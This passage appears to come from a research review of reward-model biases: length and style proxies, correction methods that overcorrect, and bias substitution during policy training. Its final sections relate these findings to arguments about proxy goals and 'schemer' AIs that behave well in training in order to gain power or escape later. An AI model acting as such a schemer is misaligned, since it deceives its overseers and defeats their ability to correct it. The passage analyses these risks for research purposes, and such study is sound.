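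Removing the direction from Skywork-Llama-8B slightly strengthened the link between score and length on RewardBench 2, from 0.267 to 0.305. This model penalises padded maths solutions, so the direction found on those solutions probably carried a penalty for length. The model already tended to score longer responses higher on more varied text, and removing the penalty strengthened that tendency.

### Overcorrection

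Shinoda and colleagues compared three corrections that need no retraining. One subtracts 0.001 points from the reward for every character. Another, length regression, estimates how the reward varies with length and subtracts the estimated effect. Their own method finds neurons whose activity tracks one of five cues, such as length or bold type, and holds those neurons at their median values.

The table gives their RM-Bench results for the reward model FsfairX, followed by the results from *DynaCF*. The last two columns repeat the earlier rough estimates of a correct response's lead on substance (s) and the bonus for the more elaborate style (b).

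| Reward model and correction | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Substance, s | Style, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, uncorrected | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| FsfairX, fixed length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| FsfairX, length regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 0.65 | −0.30 |
| FsfairX, neuron edit | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
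| Qwen3-4B, *DynaCF* | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B, *DynaCF* | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Length regression raised accuracy on the Hard split by 30 points but lowered it on the Easy split by 29, and the overall average stayed at 71.3 percent. It turned the model's style bonus into a penalty half as large, while the model's sensitivity to substance hardly changed. Overcorrection would therefore raise the score on a test that contains only pairs in which the wrong response has the better style.

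The neuron edit made almost no difference to FsfairX, where it changed fewer than 0.1 percent of neurons. In GRM, a smaller reward model, it changed 1.7 percent and raised Hard accuracy by about two points.

Overcorrection may also be why the four newer reward models tested by Fein and colleagues penalise padded solutions. Confirming this would require comparing them with otherwise identical models trained on uncurated data.

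The right strength for a correction also varies between models. Fein and colleagues removed the directions associated with confidence labels and measured how well each model's preferred label correlated with correctness. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, full removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but a correction 1.5 times as strong reduced it to 0.01. For Skywork-Llama-8B, full removal lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, so some of its preference for confident labels had been useful.

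### Why a correction can fail once a policy trains on it

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, explain why a correction can pass every test on a fixed set of responses and still fail in use. They describe each response by a list of measured cues, φ₁ to φ_K, such as length, confidence and agreement with the user. A reward model's linear reliance on these cues is the set of coefficients that makes

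g₁φ₁ + g₂φ₂ + … + g_Kφ_K

as close as possible to its scores, in average squared error, over a chosen set of responses. If φ₁ is length, the basic single-cue correction is

corrected score = r − g₁φ₁.

On the responses used to estimate g₁, the corrected score has exactly zero linear reliance on length, and its reliance on the other cues is unchanged. A check for length bias on those responses will therefore pass by construction.

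The coefficient may be wrong for other responses. Suppose a reward model gives one point per 100 words up to 300 words and nothing beyond that. If the test responses are all 100 to 300 words long, the correction subtracts one point per 100 words and removes the bias. But if the policy writes answers of 300 to 500 words, the corrected score penalises every word past 300.

Even a perfectly linear score can cause trouble, because cues are correlated in the policy's own responses. Under the usual drift penalty β, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

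(probability under the starting policy) × e^(r/β).

If the cues follow a joint bell curve in the starting policy's responses, subtracting g₁φ₁ from the reward shifts the average of any other property φ_j by

−g₁ × covariance(φ₁, φ_j) / β.

The length correction will lower the quality of answers if this policy's longer answers tend to be better, and it will make answers sound more confident if the shorter ones tend to sound surer. Both effects can occur without any change in how the reward model treats quality or confidence.

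Lamparth and colleagues use this result to prove that tests on a fixed set of responses can't establish that a correction improves true quality. They construct four starting policies that differ only in how their cues are correlated. The reward model, the correction and the test results are identical, yet the correction improves true quality for two of the policies and reduces it for the other two. Even a perfect judge of every test response could not tell the cases apart. RewardBench's accuracy scores and RM-Bench both have this limitation. The proof shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are.

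Bias substitution here means a correction that changes another unwanted cue in the policy's responses without improving true quality. A correction that lowers quality without changing any other unwanted cue is called an overcorrection. The definition of substitution is broader than the name suggests because it includes changes in either direction. In the proof's example of substitution, the other unwanted cue becomes less common, so no new bias has replaced the old one.

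### A length penalty and an overconfident policy

To look for substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward was the score from Skywork-Llama-8B minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. They ran each penalty with four random seeds.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
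|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions (%) | 56 | 41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, where the model only has to pick an option, did not change. Training without a length penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage, not reinforcement learning in general.

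It is less clear whether this was substitution or too strong a penalty. A lead of 8 points on the Bradley–Terry scale means odds of about 3,000 to 1, while the WebGPT labels justify an average bonus of only 0.23 for the longer response. Skywork-Llama-8B also had little length bias to remove, since its scores correlated only weakly with length on AlpacaEval. Lamparth and colleagues chose the size of the penalty by hand instead of estimating the model's reliance on length.

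Lamparth and colleagues point out that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already score lower. This may explain the rise in confidence. The phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes roughly nine tokens, so omitting it reduces the strongest penalty by about 0.7 points. The policy would have this incentive even if hedging did not affect the reward model's score.

Accuracy may have dropped because the policy learned to keep its answers short and left out facts or intermediate steps that would have helped it reach the right answer, with confidence playing little part. This would also explain why MMLU accuracy held up, if choosing an option requires little writing.

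Sycophancy did not change significantly. Lamparth and colleagues separately analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a push towards short answers might have increased endorsement. A correlation between two cues in one set of responses is evidently not enough to predict how a particular policy will behave.

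### Testing corrections on the policy's own responses

Lamparth and colleagues also retested length regression on the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had studied. On AlpacaEval, it reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 with the answers to all prompts pooled. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the correlation ended up negative for all four newer models, and stronger than before for three of them. The regression probably removed too much because the pooled figure includes differences between prompts. When one of the models was used to pick the best of several answers on GSM8K, accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

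They then reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. In five, including two that they retested themselves, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 reported better results from a policy but didn't track enough other cues to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 didn't measure the effect on a policy's quality. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence.

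Their remedy is to apply the original and corrected reward models separately to a policy, either by selecting the best of several answers or through a short training run. Researchers should then compare the answers' quality, length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeat the test with at least two different starting policies. They should also report whether the correction changed the size of the rewards. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the drift penalty, so a policy may look less biased only because it has moved less. The test can rule out substitution only for the cues it measures.

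Correcting several cues together may reduce the risk. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edit only the final linear layer of a reward model. Their method learns a separate correction for each of several cues, then selects the ones that most affect the scores on a new dataset. On the Hard split of RM-Bench, combined corrections raised average accuracy by 8.3 points across five reward models, compared with 6.2 for the best-ranked single correction. They tested only the Hard split, so the result doesn't show whether the models overcorrected.

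The results from policy training are more reassuring. Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen policy and a Llama policy with GRPO, using either the original or the corrected version of a Mistral reward model, and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the answers. For the Qwen policy, the corrected reward reduced average length from 331 to 285 words and the sycophancy score from 0.08 to 0.04, while quality rose from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10. For the Llama policy, length and sycophancy also fell, and quality stayed at 4.0. Fixing one bias therefore doesn't always make another worse. But these comparisons leave out stated confidence and accuracy on factual questions, the measures that got worse under the length penalty.

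### Debiased models can encode the cue more accessibly

A model can stop using a cue without losing the information. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI and similar datasets, where BERT often relies on word overlap. One way to discourage this is to train a weak model to pick up the shortcut, then give less weight to examples that the weak model gets right:

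loss = −(1 − p_weak)^γ × log p_main.

Here p_weak and p_main are the probabilities that the weak and main models give the correct label, and a larger γ means stronger debiasing.

Mendelson and Belinkov used Voita and Titov's coding method to measure how easily a cue could be extracted from inside the main model. They divided the bits needed to send the cue's labels without a probe by the bits needed with one. A higher ratio, called the compression ratio, means that the cue is more extractable. One cue they tested was whether the second sentence was a run of words from the first.

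| BERT model trained on MNLI | Compression | Accuracy where the cue misleads (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.9 | Not applicable |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Most accurate debiased model | 4.7 | 57.6 |

The debiased model relied on the cue far less, yet the cue was easier to extract from its representations. Increasing γ from 1 to 4 raised the compression further. This makes some sense, because a model must represent word overlap to detect when it is misleading.

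The pattern has exceptions. On SNLI, a similar dataset, two debiasing methods made word overlap less extractable but still improved accuracy on misleading examples. Across methods, more successful debiasing correlated with higher extractability in six of seven comparisons. The correlation was negative in the seventh, which tested negation words in MNLI. Each comparison includes only six to eight models, and none of the seven correlations is statistically significant by itself.

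For reward models, the result suggests that a cue's extractability after training is not a reliable measure of how much the model relies on it. This is another reason to measure extractability in the base model instead.

### Does substitution reveal a ranking of cues?

If reward models rely on the most available cue that predicts the labels, blocking length during training should make them rely on the next most available one. That might be formatting, with correctness much lower in the ranking. When a policy shifts from one cue to another, the change can look like a move down this ranking.

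The length-penalty experiment can't show that some cues are more available to the reward model than others, because the reward model was frozen. It scored confidence, formatting and correctness the same way under every penalty, and only the policy changed. Correlations between cues, combined with pressure on the policy to earn a high reward, could produce the same outcome even if all the cues were equally available to the reward model.

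Retraining is a better test, but the results so far don't clearly show models switching from one proxy to another. Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained reward models against several biases at once. This improved results for length, jargon and vagueness without lowering general accuracy. With *DynaCF*, the smaller model became less sensitive to style and apparently better at judging substance. But both methods act on several surface cues together, so neither shows what a model relies on instead when it loses only one.

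Which cue increases should depend on the starting policy if correlations are responsible, but more on the reward model and its base if a ranking is responsible. Shinoda and colleagues trained the same Gemma policy on preferences labelled by two reward models, each with and without a length penalty. With both reward models, the penalty produced shorter answers with fewer paragraphs and less bold type, as one would expect if these features tend to occur together.

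Exclamation marks did not follow this pattern. With GRM as the reward model, the penalty raised their average number from 0.50 to 0.66 per answer, while with FsfairX the average stayed at 0.24. Correlations in the starting policy's answers can't fully explain this difference, since the starting policy was the same. A ranking doesn't explain it well either, because the penalty had made GRM's preference labels less favourable to exclamation marks. The preferred response had more of them in 59 percent of pairs, down from 68 percent. The averages are below one exclamation mark per answer, so the increase may also be partly chance.

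## What does the case suggest about proxies in alignment training?

Some AI safety researchers expect training to give advanced AI systems simpler goals than their developers intended. Reward models look like a small, measurable example, because many of them reward length and style, which are simpler than quality. But researchers use "simple" in several senses when they argue about goals, and the evidence on length and style bears on only some of them.

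### Arguments that training favours simple goals

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) separates the purpose that training gives a system from any goal that the system itself pursues. A bottle cap has the purpose of keeping water in, but it doesn't pursue a goal. A network does pursue a goal if it searches through possible plans for the one that scores best on an internal objective. Developers can't set that objective directly, because training only checks whether the network's behaviour earns reward.

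Suppose a network is trained to find the door in a maze, and every door in training is red. A network that seeks doors and one that seeks red things will earn the same reward until one of them meets a blue door. Hubinger and colleagues expect proxies like redness to be common, because many objectives fit the training data and some will probably have a shorter description than the intended one.

A proxy can also save computation. A child who dislikes pain avoids stubbing its toe without working out that the injury would slightly lower its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to do. Training may also find a proxy first, because it improves a network through small changes. To pursue the intended objective, the network has to model both how its actions affect the proxy and how the proxy affects the objective, and the second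 model is of little use without the first.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines the more alarming possibility that a model behaves well during training because this will help it gain power later. One argument for expecting such "schemers" is that they outnumber the other possible high-reward models, since almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, while the others need fairly specific goals. Carlsmith doubts that this count is strong evidence, because training may favour the less numerous kind, just as someone who prefers Mexican food may choose it in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Carlsmith is more persuaded by a "hazy" version of the argument, in which the many routes to scheming are a reason to take it seriously unless something about training rules it out.

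A related argument is that training is free to give a schemer a very simple goal. Carlsmith estimates how many parameters this would save. If a model with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1 percent of them to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most about a million parameters. A schemer would need these concepts anyway to behave well in training, so a simpler goal would shorten only the pointer to a concept. Even with 2⁵⁰ concepts, an efficient pointer takes about 50 bits on average, which at one parameter per bit is a negligible share of the model. Carlsmith concludes that the simplicity advantage is probably small and gives more weight to the extra reasoning that scheming requires, which counts against scheming.

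### The objection from overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same kind of counting would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign a possible sum to every pair of numbers, and about 10^430,096,561 of them fit the training problems. Almost all of these give wrong answers to new problems, yet real networks do learn to add.

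Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility unless there is a reason to favour some. Its results depend on how one divides the possibilities, and training does not pick functions at random. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

Several replies published with the essay object that it should count settings of a network's parameters rather than functions. Many settings can compute the same function, and simpler functions have more of them. Suppose a network has 1,000 bits of memory. A general rule for addition takes 100 bits and leaves 900 free, so 2⁹⁰⁰ settings implement it. A table of memorised answers takes 600 bits, so 2⁴⁰⁰ settings implement it. The general rule has 2⁵⁰⁰ times as many settings, so counting settings correctly predicts that the network will generalise.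 On this view, the counting argument and the simplicity argument are two versions of the same argument.

That reply defends the counting argument by relying on simplicity. As another comment on Belrose and Pope's essay points out, we can infer little from the number of goals alone if some are far more probable than others. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of the argument: there are many more Xs than Ys, so we should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. For reward models, the labels and the pretrained network give us strong reasons to expect some rules over others. Counting might predict that a reward model will adopt some proxy, but it can't explain why independently trained models make the same mistakes about verbose answers.

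### Which sense of simplicity each argument needs

| Argument | Sense of simplicity | Evidence from reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Training favours goals with short descriptions | Length of a program that does the same thing | Weak, because the base model also affects what a reward model learns |
| A simple goal frees parameters for other work | Number of parameters needed to use a concept as a goal | None so far |
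| A proxy saves computation | Little computation at run time | Plausible, since a score usually comes from one pass through the network |
| Training reaches proxies first | A short path from the current network | The closest match to extractability and learning speed |
| Scheming is unlikely because networks prefer smooth functions | Output that changes little with the input | Mixed, because reward models react sharply to a short hedge |

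The program-length version of simplicity has the least support, and it doesn't account for where training starts. In the replies to Belrose and Pope, parameter settings are counted as if training drew one at random, but reward training starts from a particular pretrained network and often makes only one pass through the data. The distance from that network to a rule probably matters more than the number of settings that implement the rule.

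Carlsmith discusses a similar idea for goals. When a model first understands that it is in training, further training may push it towards the nearest goal that earns the maximum reward. Schemers' goals might be nearby because there are so many of them. But goals more closely tied to the reward also have an advantage, because earlier training has shaped the model around rewarded behaviour. Evidence that reward models adopt easily extracted cues supports the idea that the starting point matters, but it doesn't show which kind of goal is nearer.

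The computation argument is worth testing on reward models. An ordinary reward model has to judge a ten-step proof with a fixed amount of computation, and measuring the proof's length takes almost none. If this is why the model relies on length, a judge that writes out its reasoning before scoring should rely on length less, even with the same base model and labels.

Belrose and Pope's own simplicity argument is that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, while a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. This bias is not decisive, since a seven-word hedge can reverse a reward model's judgement. But hedges are common in ordinary text, and signs that a model could safely escape would be much rarer, so training might never have taught the model to respond to them.

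Any of these accounts can also become circular. Carlsmith warns against "trivial simplicity", in which an outcome counts as simple just because it was likely in the first place. Calling length "available" because reward models use it is the same mistake.

### From labels to behaviour

The reward-model case could support a broader claim about alignment training through four steps:

1. The labels leave several scoring rules open.
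2. Pretraining makes some of those rules easier to use than others.
3. Reward training gives the easier rules too much weight.
4. The policy then optimises whatever the reward model rewards.

**Several rules fit the data.** The labels exclude more rules than the maze does, because a length-only rule gets 44 percent of WebGPT pairs wrong. With enough comparisons of every kind of response, the Bradley–Terry formula would determine all the scores for a prompt up to a constant, but real data cover only some responses. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a larger sample doesn't solve the problem, because a cue correlated with quality can look like part of quality.

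Two reward models can rank every answer identically and still produce different policies, because the sizes of the scores matter as well as their order. Suppose a policy starts out equally likely to write any of three answers, and the drift penalty β is 1. If the answers score 0, 1 and 2, the best policy writes the top answer 67 percent of the time. If they score 0, 1 and 5, that rises to 98 percent.

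The number of possible proxies matters less than whether the data can distinguish them from quality. Hubinger and colleagues worry that ruling out every simpler alternative becomes exponentially harder as the intended objective gets more complex, because each extra bit of description length doubles the number of possible alternatives. But a single example can rule out many alternatives at once. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal and notes that 100 training steps would overcome those odds if each step halved the possibilities. Similarly, 20 well-chosen preference pairs could rule out a million proxies. But no number of ordinary pairs can separate quality from whatever the raters approve of, because the raters supply the labels.

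**Pretraining makes some rules easier to learn.** The experiments with grammar and sentiment support this step. Cruz and colleagues caution that they tested only one pair of cues at a time and that more capable models may behave differently. We still lack comparable measurements for the base models of real reward models.

**Training gives easy rules too much weight.** This is the least secure step, because a reward model that can't judge quality well should give length some weight, and several recent models penalise padding instead of rewarding it. Training can also go wrong in ways that have little to do with simplicity. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models did better on training pairs when the user's preference was stronger, but on unseen pairs the strength of the preference made little difference except in extreme cases. They conclude that the models used capacity to memorise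 clear cases when it was needed for difficult ones. In one of the two datasets, however, the training objective used the strength of the preference, which may explain part of the result.

There is good evidence that the policy optimises the reward in the case of length, which accounted for nearly all of the policy's gain on WebGPT. But the result also depends on what the policy tended to write before training. A policy that writes long answers may also have learned a habit of adding another example or a closing summary, without having length as a goal. The arguments about goals need a further step, from rewarded behaviour to an objective that the system pursues in new situations, and reward models provide no evidence for that step.

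### Where the comparison breaks down

A reward model scores text and pursues no goals. In the terms used by Hubinger and colleagues, its length bias is an outer alignment problem, a gap between the objective developers give the policy and the one they intended. Hubinger and colleagues' main argument about proxies concerns inner alignment, the gap between the objective given to the policy and the one the trained policy pursues. A perfect reward model would solve outer alignment, but the policy trained on it could still pursue a different objective.

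Their paper also considers a system that combines a network trained to predict reward with a built-in search procedure, similar to best-of-n with a reward model. They expect this to prevent some proxies, because training selects the network for accurate predictions rather than for the behaviour that results. But they warn that training would still not fully determine the network's predictions on unfamiliar inputs. A direct example is a reward model that gives high scores to long answers even when they miss the question.

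Belrose and Pope draw a more reassuring lesson from a similar system. They imagine a hospital where a language model proposes N plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If N is very large, they expect absurd plans, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating. They don't expect plans to hack the server, because other plans would better match the simple features that the classifier learned from past cases. This fits reward models, where stronger optimisation has mostly produced longer, more formatted or more confident answers. But a hospital that never operates would be dangerous even without any scheming. The classifier also only filters proposals from a fixed language model, whereas a policy that learns through reinforcement over long tasks could discover strategies that the original model would hardly ever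 propose.

A more basic difference is that training can't reveal a successful schemer, because it gives the desired answer whenever it believes it is in training. Researchers can expose a length bias by writing a short, correct answer and a long, wrong one, but no equivalent pair would expose the schemer.

Label noise also makes reward models a poor guide to cases where several goals earn the same maximum reward. When a quarter of the labels are wrong, relying on a proxy may be the best use of limited information, but noise can't explain why a network chooses red things over doors in a maze where the reward is always correct.

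A comment on Belrose and Pope's essay describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which a game-playing policy learned to run to the right because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to fix this. The WebGPT reward model was trained on far more evidence against length and still relied on it. One likely reason for the difference is that the game's reward was always correct, and a coin is much easier to recognise than a good answer.

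Length and bold type are also unusually easy to audit, since a short program can measure them. Other cues that reward models learn are harder to anticipate. In the Community Alignment data, Verhoeven and colleagues found that models did much worse on unseen pairs from users who had at most completed secondary school. These users came almost entirely from a second wave of recruitment, and the researchers found no difference in their English or their topics that would explain the result. They infer that the models had memorised something specific to this group from its prompts and preferences, which a check for length, lists and flattery would not have detected.

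### Would stronger pretraining help?

A stronger base model should make quality easier to judge, but it may also recognise subtler proxies. The limited evidence is mixed. Among the newer Skywork models built on Qwen, the larger one was much better at spotting errors and relied somewhat less on style. But Verhoeven and colleagues found little change with a larger base model.

Carlsmith's estimate suggests why length might lose its advantage. In the earlier example, a quality rule that predicts 65 percent of the labels and takes 2,000 more bits to describe than a length rule needs about 35,000 pairs to overtake it. If pretraining has already produced a usable representation of quality, the difference may be closer to 50 bits, and 900 pairs would be enough.

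But a model that represents quality this well will probably also represent what raters tend to approve of. Suppose approval predicts 70 percent of the labels. By the same formula, it saves about 0.053 more bits per pair than quality does, or 1.4 million bits over 26 million pairs. That saving would probably outweigh the added complexity, even if approval were a much more complicated concept than quality. The model would then favour answers that seem complete to the raters or contain errors they can't detect.

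If a reward model learned to predict raters' approval instead of quality, simplicity would have little to do with it, because approval would predict the labels better. Stronger pretraining could therefore reduce reliance on length while making the reward model better at reproducing the raters' mistakes. Carlsmith finds it plausible that RLHF will leave some models motivated by something close to human approval. Cruz and colleagues suggest choosing pretraining data that strengthen desirable features. That might help a model tell quality from length, but separating quality from approval requires labels from someone who can catch errors the raters miss, or from a reliable automatic check.

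### Do proxies require preference data?

A reward can favour length even if it isn't learned from preference labels. For example, a judge can score answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge checks one by one. If most of the points are for including something, a longer answer has more chances to earn them.

Suppose each paragraph has a 20 percent chance of supplying any given required point and a 5 percent chance of making any given kind of error. The table shows the expected score out of 10.

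| Rubric | Two paragraphs | Six paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points for inclusions, 2 for avoiding errors | 4.7 | 7.4 |
| 2 points for inclusions, 8 for avoiding errors | 7.9 | 7.4 |

The first rubric favours the long answer and the second slightly favours the short one, although neither mentions length. This difference doesn't depend on a network's preference for simple rules. Under the first rubric, the longer answer deserves some of its extra reward because it covers more of the required points. The extra reward becomes a proxy problem when a policy learns to mention each point briefly without helping the reader, or when the rubric leaves out most of the ways an answer can be wrong.

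A policy can learn a proxy even when its reward is always correct. The policy in the coin game learned to run right under such a reward. In experiments by Cruz and colleagues, a sentiment classifier supplied the reward and the target cue always determined the reward's sign, yet some policies followed an easier cue in the prompt. Lamparth and colleagues apply their account of bias substitution to any numerical reward, including rubric scores and rewards that a program can verify. In these cases, the training signal does not separate the target from something that accompanies it. Preference data add two further problems, the raters' tastes and their errors.

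### What each side can take from reward models

Hubinger and colleagues can cite reward models as evidence that a learned predictor of human judgement may go wrong on new inputs, and that optimisation will then exploit the mistake. The case also fits their suggestion that networks find proxies before more complex objectives, although researchers haven't recorded whether reward models learn length before quality. It doesn't support the claim that training generally favours goals with short descriptions, or show that trained networks contain goals at all.

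The kind of proxy that reward models adopt is the evidence most relevant to Carlsmith's argument. If training selected strongly for simplicity regardless of the path it took, a model trained to collect gold coins could end up wanting to maximise hydrogen, provided that were the simplest long-term goal. Carlsmith doubts such predictions and expects a model's goals to be more closely connected to whatever was prominent in training. Length, formatting and confident wording all have that connection. This makes an arbitrary goal less likely, but a model could still learn a distorted version of what developers rewarded, such as approval without accuracy.

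Belrose and Pope can fairly say that reward models don't behave like random draws from all the rules that fit the data. The models share biases that are regular enough to study and often to correct. But reward models are a counterexample to Belrose and Pope's further claim that deep learning is strongly biased towards generalising as humans want, since some favour wordier rewrites that people tend to reject.
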